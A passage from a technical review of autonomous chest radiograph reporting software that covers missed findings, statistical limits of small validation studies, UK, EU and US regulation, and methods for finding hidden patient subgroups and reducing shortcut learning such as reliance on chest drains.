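Storey and colleagues report that most of the missed findings in their trial were subtle or overlapped other structures. The Danish examples fit that description. For example, the software missed a barely visible rib fracture at all three thresholds and, only at the lowest, a tumour that looked like harmless thickening of the lung's lining. Subtle forms of a disease are hidden subgroups, and Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had predicted failures on them.

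It is much less clear whether misses also cluster by age, sex, ethnicity or the absence of a medical device. The 2023 Danish study had one critical miss and the Dutch study had four urgent ones, far too few to show a pattern. Schalekamp and colleagues found no significant difference in AUC between their two hospitals, but they did not break down the misses by type of patient. Even the 31 British misses are too few to reveal anything but a very strong cluster.

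Autonomous reporting could miss disease more often in some groups of patients than in others. In the Boston data, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues' networks were more likely to label ill patients "no finding" if the patients were women or young. In an autonomous system, that label becomes the final report. A network that relies on tubes and wires would also give its lowest disease scores to patients who have none, so untreated patients would be the most likely to go without human review. Seah and colleagues' results for pneumothorax without drains are reassuring about Annalise CXR, though the study measured AUC and not how many such patients fall below a sign-off threshold.

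Some radiographs should never reach the software. Schalekamp and colleagues used file tags or visual inspection to exclude 102 radiographs of children, 297 taken at the bedside and 11 that did not show the whole chest. An autonomous system has to make these exclusions automatically, and file tags can be wrong. The Royal College of Radiologists' guidance, *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices*, devotes an appendix to misdiagnosis in children when a hospital uses AI outside its intended purpose.

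*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (Selby, González Solares and colleagues, 2025) presents tools for checking films, developed using data from 39 centres in seven countries. Like the quality checks on retinal photographs, such tools do not protect against a model overlooking a subtle tumour on a technically perfect film.

### Why a clean record proves little

Suppose a product misses a share p of critical cases. The chance that it misses none in a test with n critical cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

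n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. With no misses in 60 critical cases, the bound is about 5%, so a product that misses nearly one critical case in 20 could still produce that result.

The Dutch study had 19 critical cases and no misses. The rule gives an upper bound of 16% on the miss rate, and the exact calculation gives 15%. Reducing the bound to 1% would take about 300 critical cases, or about 26,000 radiographs at the rate in the Dutch hospitals. Reducing it to 0.1% would take about 264,000 radiographs. For a subgroup that makes up a fifth of the critical cases, each bound would take five times as many radiographs.

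Oxipit's 9,579 films from Oulu came from primary care, where critical findings are scarce. With few critical cases to miss, the absence of misses is weaker evidence than the number of films suggests.

*Accuracy of an artificial intelligence-enabled diagnostic assistance device* reports that a similar product caught 62 of 64 abnormal films, but the sample is so small that the true miss rate could be as high as 11%.

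The 2023 Danish study had many more critical cases, and its critical miss rate was below 1% even allowing for the margin of error. But its broad definition of "critical" covered 40% of all films. If, say, 30 of the 617 critical cases had been untreated pneumothoraces and the AI had flagged all 30, the true miss rate for these patients, who most need an alarm, could still be as high as about 10%.

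### The arguments for and against

Supporters of autonomous reporting point first to the shortage of radiologists. The UK has about 30% fewer than it needs, and an estimated 330,000 X-rays have waited more than 30 days for a report, according to Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) in *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*. While they wait, these X-rays also lack an effective human check, as they would under autonomous reporting.

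Supporters also point out that radiologists make mistakes. In the 2023 Danish study, radiologists' reports missed 6.5% of critical abnormalities. Oxipit puts the rate of clinically significant errors in radiologists' reports at one in 552 studies. This figure is not directly comparable with the one in 400 from the British trial, because radiologists read every film, including the difficult ones that the software leaves to them.

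The time saved may be modest. Leiden's radiologists spend three to four minutes on each film and report about 23,000 a year. Signing off 15–20% of them automatically would save roughly 170 to 310 hours a year, and probably less, because normal films are quicker to read than abnormal ones.

Faster handling of films doesn't necessarily help patients. The English LungIMPACT trial used 93,326 X-rays to test software that moved suspicious films up the queue. AuntMinnie's *Study finds that AI fails to speed lung cancer diagnosis* reports that the median time to a CT scan was 53 days with or without the software. The trial tested prioritization, not autonomous sign-off, but it suggests that delays after the report can cancel out time gained before it.

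Critics worry about changes in the mix of patients. At the 99.0% threshold in the 2024 Danish study, about 3.5% of the signed-off films were remarkable. If the software kept the same sensitivity and specificity in a screening clinic where only 10% of films were remarkable, that share would fall to 0.2%. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* gives a range of 1% to 20% for the prevalence of disease in preventive examinations, so screening is a much safer setting in this respect. The share would rise if a hospital took a threshold that worked in screening and applied it to emergency patients.

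A human reader also uses information that isn't in the film. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan even if the radiograph is normal. An automatic report of "normal" could falsely reassure the referring doctor.

Hospitals usually find reporting errors by comparing one reader's opinion with another's, which they can't do when only software has read the film. Nash and colleagues propose that radiologists report a random sample of the films the software signs off. This would reveal a sudden, large drop in performance, but it is a weak test for rare errors. At the rate in the British trial, a 5% sample of a year's sign-offs would contain about 620 films and only one or two clinically significant misses.

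An alternative is to keep the radiologist and use the software as a second reader. Topff, Beets-Tan, Hartkamp and colleagues evaluated this design on 25,104 radiographs and concluded that it could detect reporting errors, though clinically relevant errors were rare. This design gives patients two chances of a correct diagnosis, but it saves no reading time.

On present evidence, the case for autonomous sign-off is strongest in screening clinics that see mostly healthy adults, have long reporting delays and run the AI at very high sensitivity. It is weakest in emergency departments, where untreated critical disease is more common and no study has yet included enough cases of each critical disease.

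### What the law allows

European certification permits Oxipit to sell ChestLink for autonomous use. According to Oxipit's *What is 'autonomous reporting' in medical imaging?*, the certificate describes a "standalone computer assisted diagnostic medical device for chest X-ray analysis and reporting" and allows sales in 32 European markets. But certification does not determine who must sign a report, so a hospital can own the software and still be unable to use it autonomously. In its account of Leiden, Oxipit attributes the requirement for a physician's validation to Dutch medical law and the EU's AI Act.

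In England, the medical radiation regulations, IR(ME)R, require a clinical evaluation of every exposure. The NHS's *Complying with Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations (IR(ME)R)* states that only qualified and trained human operators can be responsible for this evaluation, and that AI may support human decisions but not replace them. Nash and colleagues conclude that autonomous reporting is currently illegal throughout the UK. They add that data protection law would probably require hospitals to let patients opt out even if the radiation rules changed.

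On 10 September 2026, a commission set up by the UK's medical devices regulator published its *Recommendations for a future regulatory framework* (2026). The recommendations include continuous monitoring of AI devices in use and stronger powers to protect patients, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *RCR welcomes expert commission's blueprint for healthcare AI regulation* (2026). They do not change the law, and the government said it would respond separately.

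In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorize software that makes a diagnosis without a clinician's reading, as it did with IDx-DR. Its recent decisions on chest radiographs concern tools with a different purpose. *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (Hall, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the agency cleared software that helps detect and locate lung nodules, pneumothorax and other abnormalities. In June, Aidoc announced that the FDA had given its First Read software a Breakthrough Device Designation, which speeds up review but does not allow sales.

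First Read writes a preliminary report for a radiologist, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026). A confident error in the draft can mislead the radiologist, who still has the image and can correct the error. After an autonomous sign-off, nobody has the chance to correct it unless the referring doctor asks for another opinion.

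A clinic in Singapore has tried an arrangement between the two. Since January 2025, its primary care doctors have been able to act on a film before a radiologist reports it if Lunit's software classifies it as normal. According to *Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences*, every film still goes to a radiologist, and reports on the "normal" ones are due by the next day. A pneumothorax that the software missed could therefore go untreated overnight, but a radiologist would still read the film.

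## Finding hidden subgroups before deployment

A manufacturer can't report how well its software finds collapsed lungs in patients without chest drains unless someone has thought to label which patients have drains. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to find such subgroups: giving the test images finer labels, having a clinician review the model's errors, and clustering the images by computer. All three need only a test set, so nobody has to relabel the much larger training set.

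### Finer labels and error reviews

In schema completion, experts list the subclasses of a disease in advance and label the test images accordingly. This gives a separate sensitivity or AUC for each subclass, such as subtle or cervical hip fractures. A professional body could set the list so that every manufacturer reported the same subgroups. But experts can list only the subclasses they know about, and labelling every one that might matter takes too long. A new treatment or disease can also make the list out of date.

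In error auditing, a clinician looks through the model's false alarms and missed cases for a shared feature, then labels it across the test set and compares the model's performance on images with and without it. A radiologist noticed the missing chest drains this way. The clinician doesn't have to predict the problem, and needs to label only the features that look suspicious.

Error auditing is limited because someone has to notice the pattern. A radiologist can spot a missing drain but not the faint scanner traces that networks can detect. Rare subgroups are also easy to overlook, because even a model that always fails on them makes only a few mistakes. A tool like SF-Visuals lets a clinician review the most confident errors first, which would especially help with finding silent failures.

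### Clustering a model's features

For their third approach, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues extracted the features that the network computes just before its softmax output from all the test images with the same disease label. They used k-means, which puts each image in the cluster whose average features are closest to its own, to divide the images into two to five clusters. Among clusters of more than 100 images, they looked for pairs with very different error rates. They then checked whether the clusters in the chosen pair also differed in the traits they had already labelled by hand.

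| Trait | Share of high-error cluster | Share of low-error cluster | Share of whole class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest drain, among pneumothoraces | 17% | 84% | 80% |
| Metalwork, among abnormal MURA cases | 29% | 26% | 11% |
| Degenerative disease, among abnormal MURA cases | 12% | 8% | 43% |

A clinician who compared the two pneumothorax clusters would probably notice the drains. But the high-error cluster doesn't include every patient without a drain. If the algorithm had made only two clusters, these percentages would mean that the high-error one held about 6% of all the pneumothoraces and a quarter of those without drains.

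The method failed on MURA. The two clusters had almost the same share of each trait, even though the network was weak on degenerative disease. The percentages suggest that most of the degenerative cases were in clusters the method did not select.

### Automated slice discovery

Later methods automate more of this search. Computer scientists call it slice discovery, "slice" being another word for subgroup. The best known method is DOMINO, which Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, designed to work in three steps:

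1. Embed: a network trained on images paired with text turns each image into an embedding. It can do the same for a phrase, and an image and a phrase that describes it get similar embeddings.
2. Slice: a statistical model groups images that look alike and on which the classifier makes the same kind of error.
3. Describe: the program averages the embeddings in each group and subtracts the average for the group's most common class. It then picks the phrase whose embedding best matches what is left.

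The second step assumes that every image belongs to one of several groups. Each group has a typical embedding, a certain mix of true labels and a certain mix of predictions. The program adjusts the groups to maximize

Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) · P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) · P(yᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ · P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ

where Sⱼ is group j, and zᵢ, yᵢ and ŷᵢ are the embedding, true label and prediction for image i. If γ is 0, only appearance matters. A higher γ favours groups with one type of error, such as pneumothoraces that the classifier called normal. If γ is too high, the images in a group may have nothing visible in common.

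To test DOMINO, Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 problems from photographs, chest radiographs and recordings of brain activity. In each problem, a classifier did badly on a known slice of the data because the slice was rare, had many wrong labels or broke a correlation that the classifier relied on. DOMINO identified the slice in 36% of the problems, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. On photographs, its top-ranked phrase named the slice correctly in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the type of slice.

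DOMINO therefore missed almost two-thirds of the slices, and the researchers warn that such tools could give developers a false sense of security. For slices caused by a correlation, a much simpler method did better on photographs by sorting the images into true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives. A developer who suspects a shortcut may therefore do as well by checking the missed cases and false alarms directly, as in an error audit.

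### Discovered subgroups compared with age and sex

Bissoto and colleagues simplified DOMINO by leaving out the true labels in the second step, so that a hospital could group new images before it had any diagnoses. It would still need diagnoses to measure accuracy in each group. The researchers formed 15 groups using validation images and applied the same grouping to separate test images.

Their experiment used two artificial marks, each linked to an enlarged heart in the training images. The researchers treated one, a set of bright vertical lines, as a trait the hospital had recorded, and the other, a hospital tag, as unrecorded. Comparing images with and without the lines did not reveal the much larger accuracy gap caused by the tag. The groups the program discovered did reveal it, although the program had no labels for either mark.

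The researchers then looked for unknown subgroups in real images. In CheXpert, the classifier for enlarged hearts was around 90% accurate on most of the discovered groups, but below 60% on some. Grouping the images by each of the 20 recorded traits, including age, sex and other diseases, revealed no group that weak. In a collection of skin lesions, the program found a group of 738 images on which the classifier was 5% accurate. The discovered groups did not correspond to age or sex in either collection, but in the skin images they matched visual traits such as the lesion's size and colour.

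These gaps are harder to interpret than the ones in the experiment with artificial marks. The program groups images partly by the classifier's predictions, and the classifier tends to be less accurate on images with a predicted probability near 50%, whatever they show. A referral rule based on confidence would already catch many of those errors. Dividing images into 15 groups will also usually produce a wider range of results than dividing them by sex.

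The skin lesion group has a similar problem. It contained 721 benign lesions and 17 malignant ones, so at an accuracy of 5%, at least 680 of the errors must have been false alarms. When cancer is this rare, most alarms are false, so the program may simply have collected the lesions that the classifier called malignant. With only 17 cancers, the group provides little evidence of how often the classifier would miss one.

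### Estimating missing records

Hospitals often lack records of the traits they want to check. CAPRA, the method in *Beyond Metadata*, uses separate networks to estimate traits such as age, sex and image quality from the image itself. Developers correct these estimates using a small set of images with real records, then compare the classifier's performance across the estimated groups.

On retinal photographs, the trait most closely linked to failure was the patient's age band. CAPRA's groups matched it for 83% of images, compared with 38% for clusters based on the images alone. Real records for about 5% of the images were enough for most of the improvement. On CheXpert, where the trait was the direction of the X-ray beam, CAPRA had no advantage (71%, compared with 72% for the image clusters).

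The researchers also added the estimated groups to five existing training methods on three datasets. Accuracy in the worst group rose in 14 of the 15 comparisons, and balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class, rose in 11. The one drop in worst-group accuracy was on CheXpert, where the method that had been strongest fell from 77.7% to 74.5%. Its balanced accuracy also fell, from 89.5% to 81.0%.

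CAPRA is in effect schema completion with most of the labelling automated. It can check only the traits in the small set of records, so it would miss a problem with chest drains unless someone had recorded the drains there.

### Grouping by appearance

In *Fairness Beyond Demographics*, Masroor, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) find subgroups without a list of traits by clustering images by a classifier's own features. They then train the classifier to perform more evenly across the clusters. On a collection of dermoscopic images, the clustering produced seven groups that corresponded only weakly to age and sex.

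The share of malignant lesions ranged from 0% in one cluster to 66% in another. The researchers report that the classifier's Brier score was worse in clusters with more cancer, and conclude that it was less reliable on severe cases. But much of this pattern follows from how the Brier score is calculated. If a share r of the lesions in a cluster is malignant, a classifier that gave every lesion the probability r would have a Brier score of r(1 − r). In the cluster with the worst score, 36% of lesions were malignant, so such a classifier would score 0.231, close to the actual score of 0.226.

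The AUCs are more informative. They ranged from 0.61 to 0.82 in the six clusters that contained any cancer, so in the weakest clusters the classifier ranked cancers above benign lesions only slightly better than chance. This is also partly expected, because lesions with similar features get similar scores.

Training on the clusters, rather than directly on groups defined by age, sex or skin type, narrowed the average AUC gap between those groups for five of the six methods the researchers tried and widened it for the other. With the best method, the gap fell from 0.082 to 0.067, and overall AUC rose slightly, from 0.901 to 0.905.

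### Does a model's feature space hide its failures?

In *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026) argue against using a model's features to find where it fails. Networks learn to ignore variation irrelevant to the diagnosis, so in their view the features often suppress the irregularities that cause errors.

One way to find hidden subgroups is to cluster radiographs by their mix of coarse and fine detail. A Fourier transform splits each radiograph into patterns that range from broad shading to fine detail, and researchers average the strength of the patterns at each level of fineness to get a profile. Images with similarly shaped profiles go into the same cluster. Sharpness, noise and the type of scanner all affect the profile.

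The team trained classifiers on CheXpert for three conditions and tested them on three other collections. For detecting fluid around the lungs in ChestX-ray14, the AUC was 0.645 in the worst spectral group. When they divided the same images by age, sex or direction of the X-ray beam, no group had an AUC below 0.824.

That worst group seems to be the outliers, since the two have the same AUC. The researchers formed the outlier group by combining every cluster of fewer than ten images. These images may share little except being unusual, so a hospital would know that they were risky but not what to fix. The AUC for outliers was below the overall figure in seven of the nine combinations of condition and collection, and above it in two. On average it was 0.086 lower, compared with 0.025 and 0.032 lower for the images that two existing novelty detectors picked out.

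These results show that spectral profiles contain useful information about errors. Halimi and colleagues did not compare their groups with those from DOMINO or another method that clusters features, so a model's features may contain this information too.

The tests of DOMINO are better evidence, but they support only half of the argument. On chest radiographs, the classifier's own features were the worst option for finding slices that were rare or badly labelled. For slices caused by a correlation, they were about as good as features from models trained on images and text. Eyuboglu and colleagues point out that a classifier that relies on a cue will probably represent that cue in its features. This also explains why simple clustering could separate pneumothoraces with and without drains. Searching a classifier's features is therefore a sensible way to find shortcuts, but it is poorly suited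 to finding signs of disease that the network never learned to detect.

### Small groups and false alarms

The more finely developers divide a test set, the less certain each result becomes. The hip fracture model found about 34 of 38 subtle fractures, a sensitivity of 90%, but its true sensitivity could be anywhere from 75% to 97%. The percentages that Masroor and colleagues published imply that their weakest cluster had 77 test images, 28 of them malignant. By a standard approximation, the true AUC for that cluster could be anywhere from 0.48, slightly worse than chance, to 0.74.

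Searching many subgroups creates a second problem, because some will look bad by chance. Suppose a model has a true sensitivity of 90% in every subgroup, and an auditor checks 40 separate subgroups with 50 diseased patients each. The auditor flags any subgroup in which the model misses 10 or more of the 50, an observed sensitivity of 80% or less. The table compares this rule with a stricter one.

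| Rule for an alarm | Chance of at least one false alarm in 40 subgroups | Chance of catching a subgroup with a true sensitivity of 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more of 50 missed | 63% | 56% |
| 13 or more of 50 missed | 4% | 19% |

The first rule will probably raise a false alarm, and it has only a slightly better than even chance of detecting a subgroup with twice the normal miss rate. The stricter rule avoids most false alarms but fails to detect four out of five such subgroups.

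The auditor can do much better by following up an alarm with a test of that one subgroup on new patients. With 200 new cases and an alarm at 30 or more misses, the chance of a false alarm is about 2%, and the chance of confirming a true sensitivity of 80% is about 97%. New patients also give a fairer estimate of the size of the problem, since the worst of 40 subgroups probably did badly partly by chance. However, 200 new cases are hard to find when the subgroup is rare.

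### Audits and regulation

The medical algorithmic audit, which Liu and colleagues proposed in 2022, includes a search for subgroups. According to *Mapping the Landscape of Care Providers' Quality Assurance Approaches for AI*, the auditor works through the errors a system might make and tests their impact in a particular clinical setting, paying close attention to differences between subgroups. The auditor can gather difficult cases based on clinical knowledge of likely pitfalls, or create them by altering images, for example with RoentMod for chest radiographs.

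*Beyond ideals* adds that such audit frameworks call for a record of the datasets, test results, plans to reduce risks, final decisions and any changes that follow the audit. For a pneumothorax detector, an auditor might start with the harm from missing an untreated case in an emergency department, collect radiographs of such cases and then record whether the hospital should restrict the software's use.

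Regulators already expect some subgroup results. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* calls them an important requirement for FDA approval and advises developers to mark the relevant subsets in their test data. In American submissions, subgroups may be based on patients' age, sex and race, the scanner and imaging protocol, or disease type and lesion size, according to *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States*. Some manufacturers make their studies large enough to reach a chosen precision in each subgroup, while others only report the margins of error.

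The FDA mostly uses the results of subgroup analyses for the device's label, though they can matter more for authorization if the manufacturer makes a specific claim about a subgroup. These analyses generally depend on knowing in advance which subgroups are important, so a hidden subgroup will be missing from the submission unless someone has already found it.

In January 2025 the FDA published more detailed draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. According to Mondaq's *AI may make your device more efficient*, the draft recommends external validation. It also recommends that manufacturers write a statistical plan beforehand, including their subgroup analyses. Such a plan limits false alarms from searching many subgroups and makes it harder for a manufacturer to leave out an unwelcome result.

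The guidance is nonbinding, and the draft is not for implementation (Federal Register, 2025). The FDA put the final version on its lower-priority list in *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* and did not finish it that year. In October 2026 the agency made it a top priority for the next 12 months, as Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*.

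The European Union's AI Act will require the instructions for a high-risk system to describe, where appropriate, how well the system performs for specific groups of people on whom it is meant to be used. Many medical imaging products count as high-risk, but this requirement does not yet apply to medical devices.

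## Training and data changes meant to remove shortcuts

Once an audit has found a shortcut, developers can try to make the model rely on it less. Their options depend on whether they know which training images contain the shortcut, have some images without it, or can edit it out.

### When the shortcut is labelled

The simplest remedy is rebalancing, which means training the network more often on rare combinations of disease and shortcut. In the chest radiographs that Jones and colleagues used to study abstention, about 5% of the training images showed fluid around the lungs without a support device. For these images to make up a quarter of those the network trains on, each would have to appear about five times as often.

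Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) changes the penalty instead. If L_g is the average penalty in group g, and the group contains n_g of the n training images, ordinary training minimizes

L_average = Σ_g (n_g / n) × L_g

while group DRO minimizes

L_DRO = max_g L_g

Suppose a group with 5% of the images has an average penalty of 1.20 and everyone else has 0.20. A change to the weights that raised the group's penalty to 1.60 and lowered everyone else's to 0.15 would reduce the overall average from 0.25 to 0.22, so ordinary training would favour it. Group DRO would not favour this change because it raises the largest group penalty.

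In practice, the algorithm trains on all the groups at once and gives more weight to those with high past penalties, as Delzer and Bender (2026) explain in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. They warn that a large network can memorize the few training images in a small group. The network's penalty for that group will then be low, but it may do no better on new patients.

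Jones and colleagues proved that abstention can make a model less accurate on a group it usually gets wrong, so they tested whether group DRO would help. On the radiographs with support devices, group DRO made accuracy much more similar across the four combinations of disease and device. The distributions of confident and unconfident errors also became more alike. Abstention then improved accuracy in the worst group almost as much as if the model had abstained without regard to group.

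This is the most direct evidence that retraining can make a confidence threshold safer for patients without a treatment device. The model needs device labels only during training. CheXpert has a label for support devices, but not one specifically for chest drains.

### Separating the disease from the shortcut

Another approach, feature disentanglement, tries to store information about the disease and the shortcut in separate parts of the network. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compared several versions. Their networks reduced each image to four numbers, two for predicting the disease (z₁) and two for predicting the shortcut (z₂). Most versions minimized

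L = L_classification + λ × D(z₁, z₂)

where D measures how strongly the two pairs depend on each other and λ sets how much that matters. One version measured this with distance correlation, which is zero only if the pairs are independent. Another trained an extra network to estimate their mutual information, the amount that one pair reveals about the other. Adversarial training, by contrast, used a single set of features and penalized the network if a second classifier could predict the shortcut from them.

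The researchers used three datasets:

- handwritten digits, with line thickness as the shortcut
- CheXpert radiographs showing fluid around the lungs, with the patient's sex as the shortcut
- retinal scans showing drusen, with an artificial image filter as the shortcut

The shortcut matched the label in 95% of images in each training set, but in only 5% of images in the hardest test.

| Method | AUC on reversed CheXpert images | AUC on reversed retinal scans | Training time on CheXpert |
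|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.46 | 0.74 | 6 minutes |
| Rebalancing | 0.84 | 0.90 | 2 minutes |
| Adversarial training | 0.64 | 0.93 | 19 minutes |
| Distance correlation | 0.49 | 0.88 | 14 minutes |
| Distance correlation with rebalancing | 0.85 | 0.98 | 3 minutes |
| Mutual information | 0.85 | 0.97 | 52 minutes |

Müller and Berens recommend combining distance correlation with rebalancing. On the retinal scans, the combination was clearly better than rebalancing alone, but on CheXpert it added only 0.01, well within the variation between training runs. The CheXpert result is more relevant to hospitals because patients' sex is a real feature of the images, although the researchers created its strong link with disease by selecting which images to use.

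The methods differed more in what the networks encoded. After rebalancing alone, another classifier could still predict patients' sex from the disease features with 67% accuracy, compared with 54% after the combination. Since the two methods had nearly the same AUC, this is further evidence that a network can encode a characteristic without depending on it for a diagnosis.

The benefit also depended on how often the shortcut matched the label in the training images. On the digits, no method helped much until they matched in more than 85% of images, while on CheXpert several methods helped at 70% to 85%.

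### A test on real chest drains

*Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) tested remedies on pneumothorax detection, with real chest drains as the shortcut. The researchers argue that an ordinary classifier learns separate disease rates for patients with and without drains. Their remedy adjusts each group's scores to what they would be if pneumothorax were equally common in both. It needs no retraining, but it requires knowing whether each new image shows a drain.

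DenseNet, a convolutional network, and MedImageInsight, a foundation model, were trained on 2,307 CheXpert images in which three-quarters of the pneumothorax cases had a drain. Training updated all of DenseNet but only a new classifier added on top of MedImageInsight.

| Model | AUC, cases with drains against controls without | AUC, cases without drains against controls with |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, ordinary training | 0.995 | 0.23 |
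| DenseNet, last layer retrained | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| DenseNet, scores corrected | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| MedImageInsight, ordinary training | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| MedImageInsight, scores corrected | 0.73 | 0.89 |

The corrected DenseNet no longer ranks treated patients far above untreated ones. The correction changed only the scores, so the network must already have contained useful information about the disease. With only 100 test images, the exact figures are uncertain.

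Like the score corrections described earlier, this one doesn't make the network better at telling an untreated pneumothorax from a healthy lung when neither patient has a drain.

Correcting both groups to a prevalence of 5% could still change who gets a second look. In the invented population of 100,000, it would bring confidence below 90% for patients with the faint lung sign but no drain, so the hospital's rule would refer 600 of the 1,000 untreated cases instead of none. However, referrals would rise from 8,750 to 22,000, and the new probabilities would be wrong for that population by design.

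### When few or no images are labelled

Just Train Twice does not need shortcut labels for its training images. It trains one model, takes that model's errors as a sign that an image belongs to a neglected group, and then trains a second model with more weight on those images. In radiology, however, some apparent errors are really mistakes in the labels, and the method would give those images more weight too.

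Last-layer retraining, or deep feature reweighting, keeps the network's features and relearns only how to combine them. The method uses a small set of images in which every combination of disease and shortcut is equally common, so it still needs some labels. The rarest combination limits the size of this set. With only 50 untreated pneumothoraces, the set would contain 200 images, 50 for each of the four combinations.

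The method also fails if the network never learned the real signs. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, tested a similar approach on everyday images with edited shortcuts. With a network pretrained on a large photograph collection, retraining only the last layer gave 95.7% accuracy in the worst group, compared with 98.2% from retraining everything. With a network trained from scratch on a different task, retraining only the last layer gave 19.0%, compared with 71.3% from retraining everything.

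Delzer and Bender studied cases where data are scarce and the shortcut is very strong. They had difficulty supplying the missing shortcut labels with a tool that groups images by the regions that influenced the model. The rare groups also had too few images for the researchers to reliably choose settings for the methods they were comparing. A hospital with only a handful of untreated cases would face the same problem.

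### Learning from a teacher trained on clean images

Knowledge distillation trains one network, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. In *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025) trained the teacher on a fifth of their images, which contained no added shortcut. They trained the student on the rest, in which an artificial mark usually accompanied the disease. Training also penalized differences between the student's predictions and the teacher's at several layers, because shortcuts can affect the early layers as well as the final one.

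The method was tested on pneumothorax in CheXpert, with either faint noise across the whole image or a small square as the shortcut. The table shows the difference in sensitivity, in percentage points, between images where the shortcut followed the training pattern and images where it did not, after training on data in which the shortcut matched the label in 95% of images.

| Method | Noise | Square in a fixed place | Square in a random place |
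|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94 | 91 | 79 |
| Group DRO | 99 | 98 | 70 |
| Just Train Twice | 98 | 95 | 67 |
| Masking random patches | 95 | 91 | 64 |
| Swapping patches between images | 98 | 33 | 14 |
| Distillation | 37 | 9 | 5 |

Distillation did best on all three, but the comparison probably overstates its advantage. Boland and colleagues used recommended settings for the competing methods without adjusting them to these data, and none of those methods had a teacher trained on clean images.

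More importantly, it is unclear whether the method works on real shortcuts. The researchers knew which images were clean because they had added the marks themselves. A teacher model trained on ordinary radiographs could learn to rely on chest drains, and the student model could learn the same shortcut from it. To prevent that, someone would have to select the teacher's training images based on whether they show a drain, which would again require labels, though for far fewer images.

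### Cropping, masking and synthetic images

If developers know where a shortcut is, they can crop it out or cover it. Cropping worked well for ink around moles, but cropping a radiograph does not remove the traces that scanners leave across the whole image. Developers can mask random patches without knowing what the shortcut is, but Boland and colleagues warn that this can hide small signs of disease. In their tests, masking did not help when the shortcut was noise.

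Synthetic images allow more precise changes. *RoentMod* (2026) uses a text prompt to add a disease to a real chest radiograph while keeping the rest of the patient's anatomy. Two radiologists judged 93% of the edited images realistic. For the six findings used in the main experiments, the requested disease was visible in 89% to 99% of images.

The researchers first used it to test four existing models. When they added one disease to a normal radiograph, the models' scores for other diseases changed too. Adding a lung mass, for example, raised one foundation model's scores for every other finding by 20 to 58 percentile points. The researchers conclude that the models were partly using signs of general illness as a shortcut, although some diseases occur together.

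They then trained a new model on real ChestX-ray14 images and edited copies. The table compares its AUC with that of an existing model trained only on real ChestX-ray14 images.

| Finding | ChestX-ray14 | CheXpert | PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.91 to 0.95 | 0.73 to 0.80 | 0.89 to 0.91 |
| Fluid in the lungs | 0.77 to 0.90 | 0.70 to 0.76 | 0.76 to 0.80 |
| Fluid around the lungs | 0.86 to 0.91 | 0.82 to 0.85 | 0.83 to 0.85 |
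| Pneumonia | 0.68 to 0.75 | 0.53 to 0.55 | 0.66 to 0.68 |
| Hernia | 0.82 to 0.92 | No data | 0.78 to 0.90 |
| Lung mass | 0.81 to 0.85 | 0.57 to 0.58 | 0.84 to 0.83 |

The external gains were mostly smaller than the internal ones. The AUC for a lung mass fell slightly on PadChest and from 0.62 to 0.61 on MIMIC-CXR, although the image generator had been trained on MIMIC-CXR. Other differences between the two models may explain some of the gains. Pneumothorax was not among the findings studied, and the researchers did not edit chest drains.

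Each edited image added only one disease, so the model developed a new tendency to underestimate other diseases once it had found one.

In counterfactual knowledge distillation, a program changes an image just enough to reverse the model's prediction, and an expert checks whether the disease itself has changed. If only the shortcut has changed, the edited image goes into the training set with its original label. Delzer and Bender found this the most consistently effective of the methods they tested. It can work even when the shortcut and the disease are perfectly correlated in the training images. In large experiments, however, a second model usually takes the expert's place, and a radiologist doing the job would have to check many images.

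Errors in that check can reduce accuracy. In one of Alavi's tests on bird photographs, researchers replaced the background to stop a network from relying on it. When 5% of the edited images also contained the wrong kind of bird, accuracy in the worst group fell from 93.4% to 63.4%.

### How removing one shortcut can strengthen another

Alavi also explains why a partial remedy can harm some patients. In a simple linear model, the real sign of disease and each shortcut add to the score when they point to the right answer and subtract from it when they point to the wrong one. The model is right if the score is above zero.

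Suppose the real sign of a pneumothorax (collapsed lung) counts as 1 unit of evidence, a chest drain as 1.5 and a hospital marker as 0.8. The marker is evidence for pneumothorax at hospital A and against it at hospital B.

| Patient with a collapsed lung and no drain | Both shortcuts in use | Only the marker removed | Only the drain removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 1 − 1.5 + 0.8 = 0.3 | 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 | 1 + 0.8 = 1.8 |
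| Hospital B | 1 − 1.5 − 0.8 = −1.3 | 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 | 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 |

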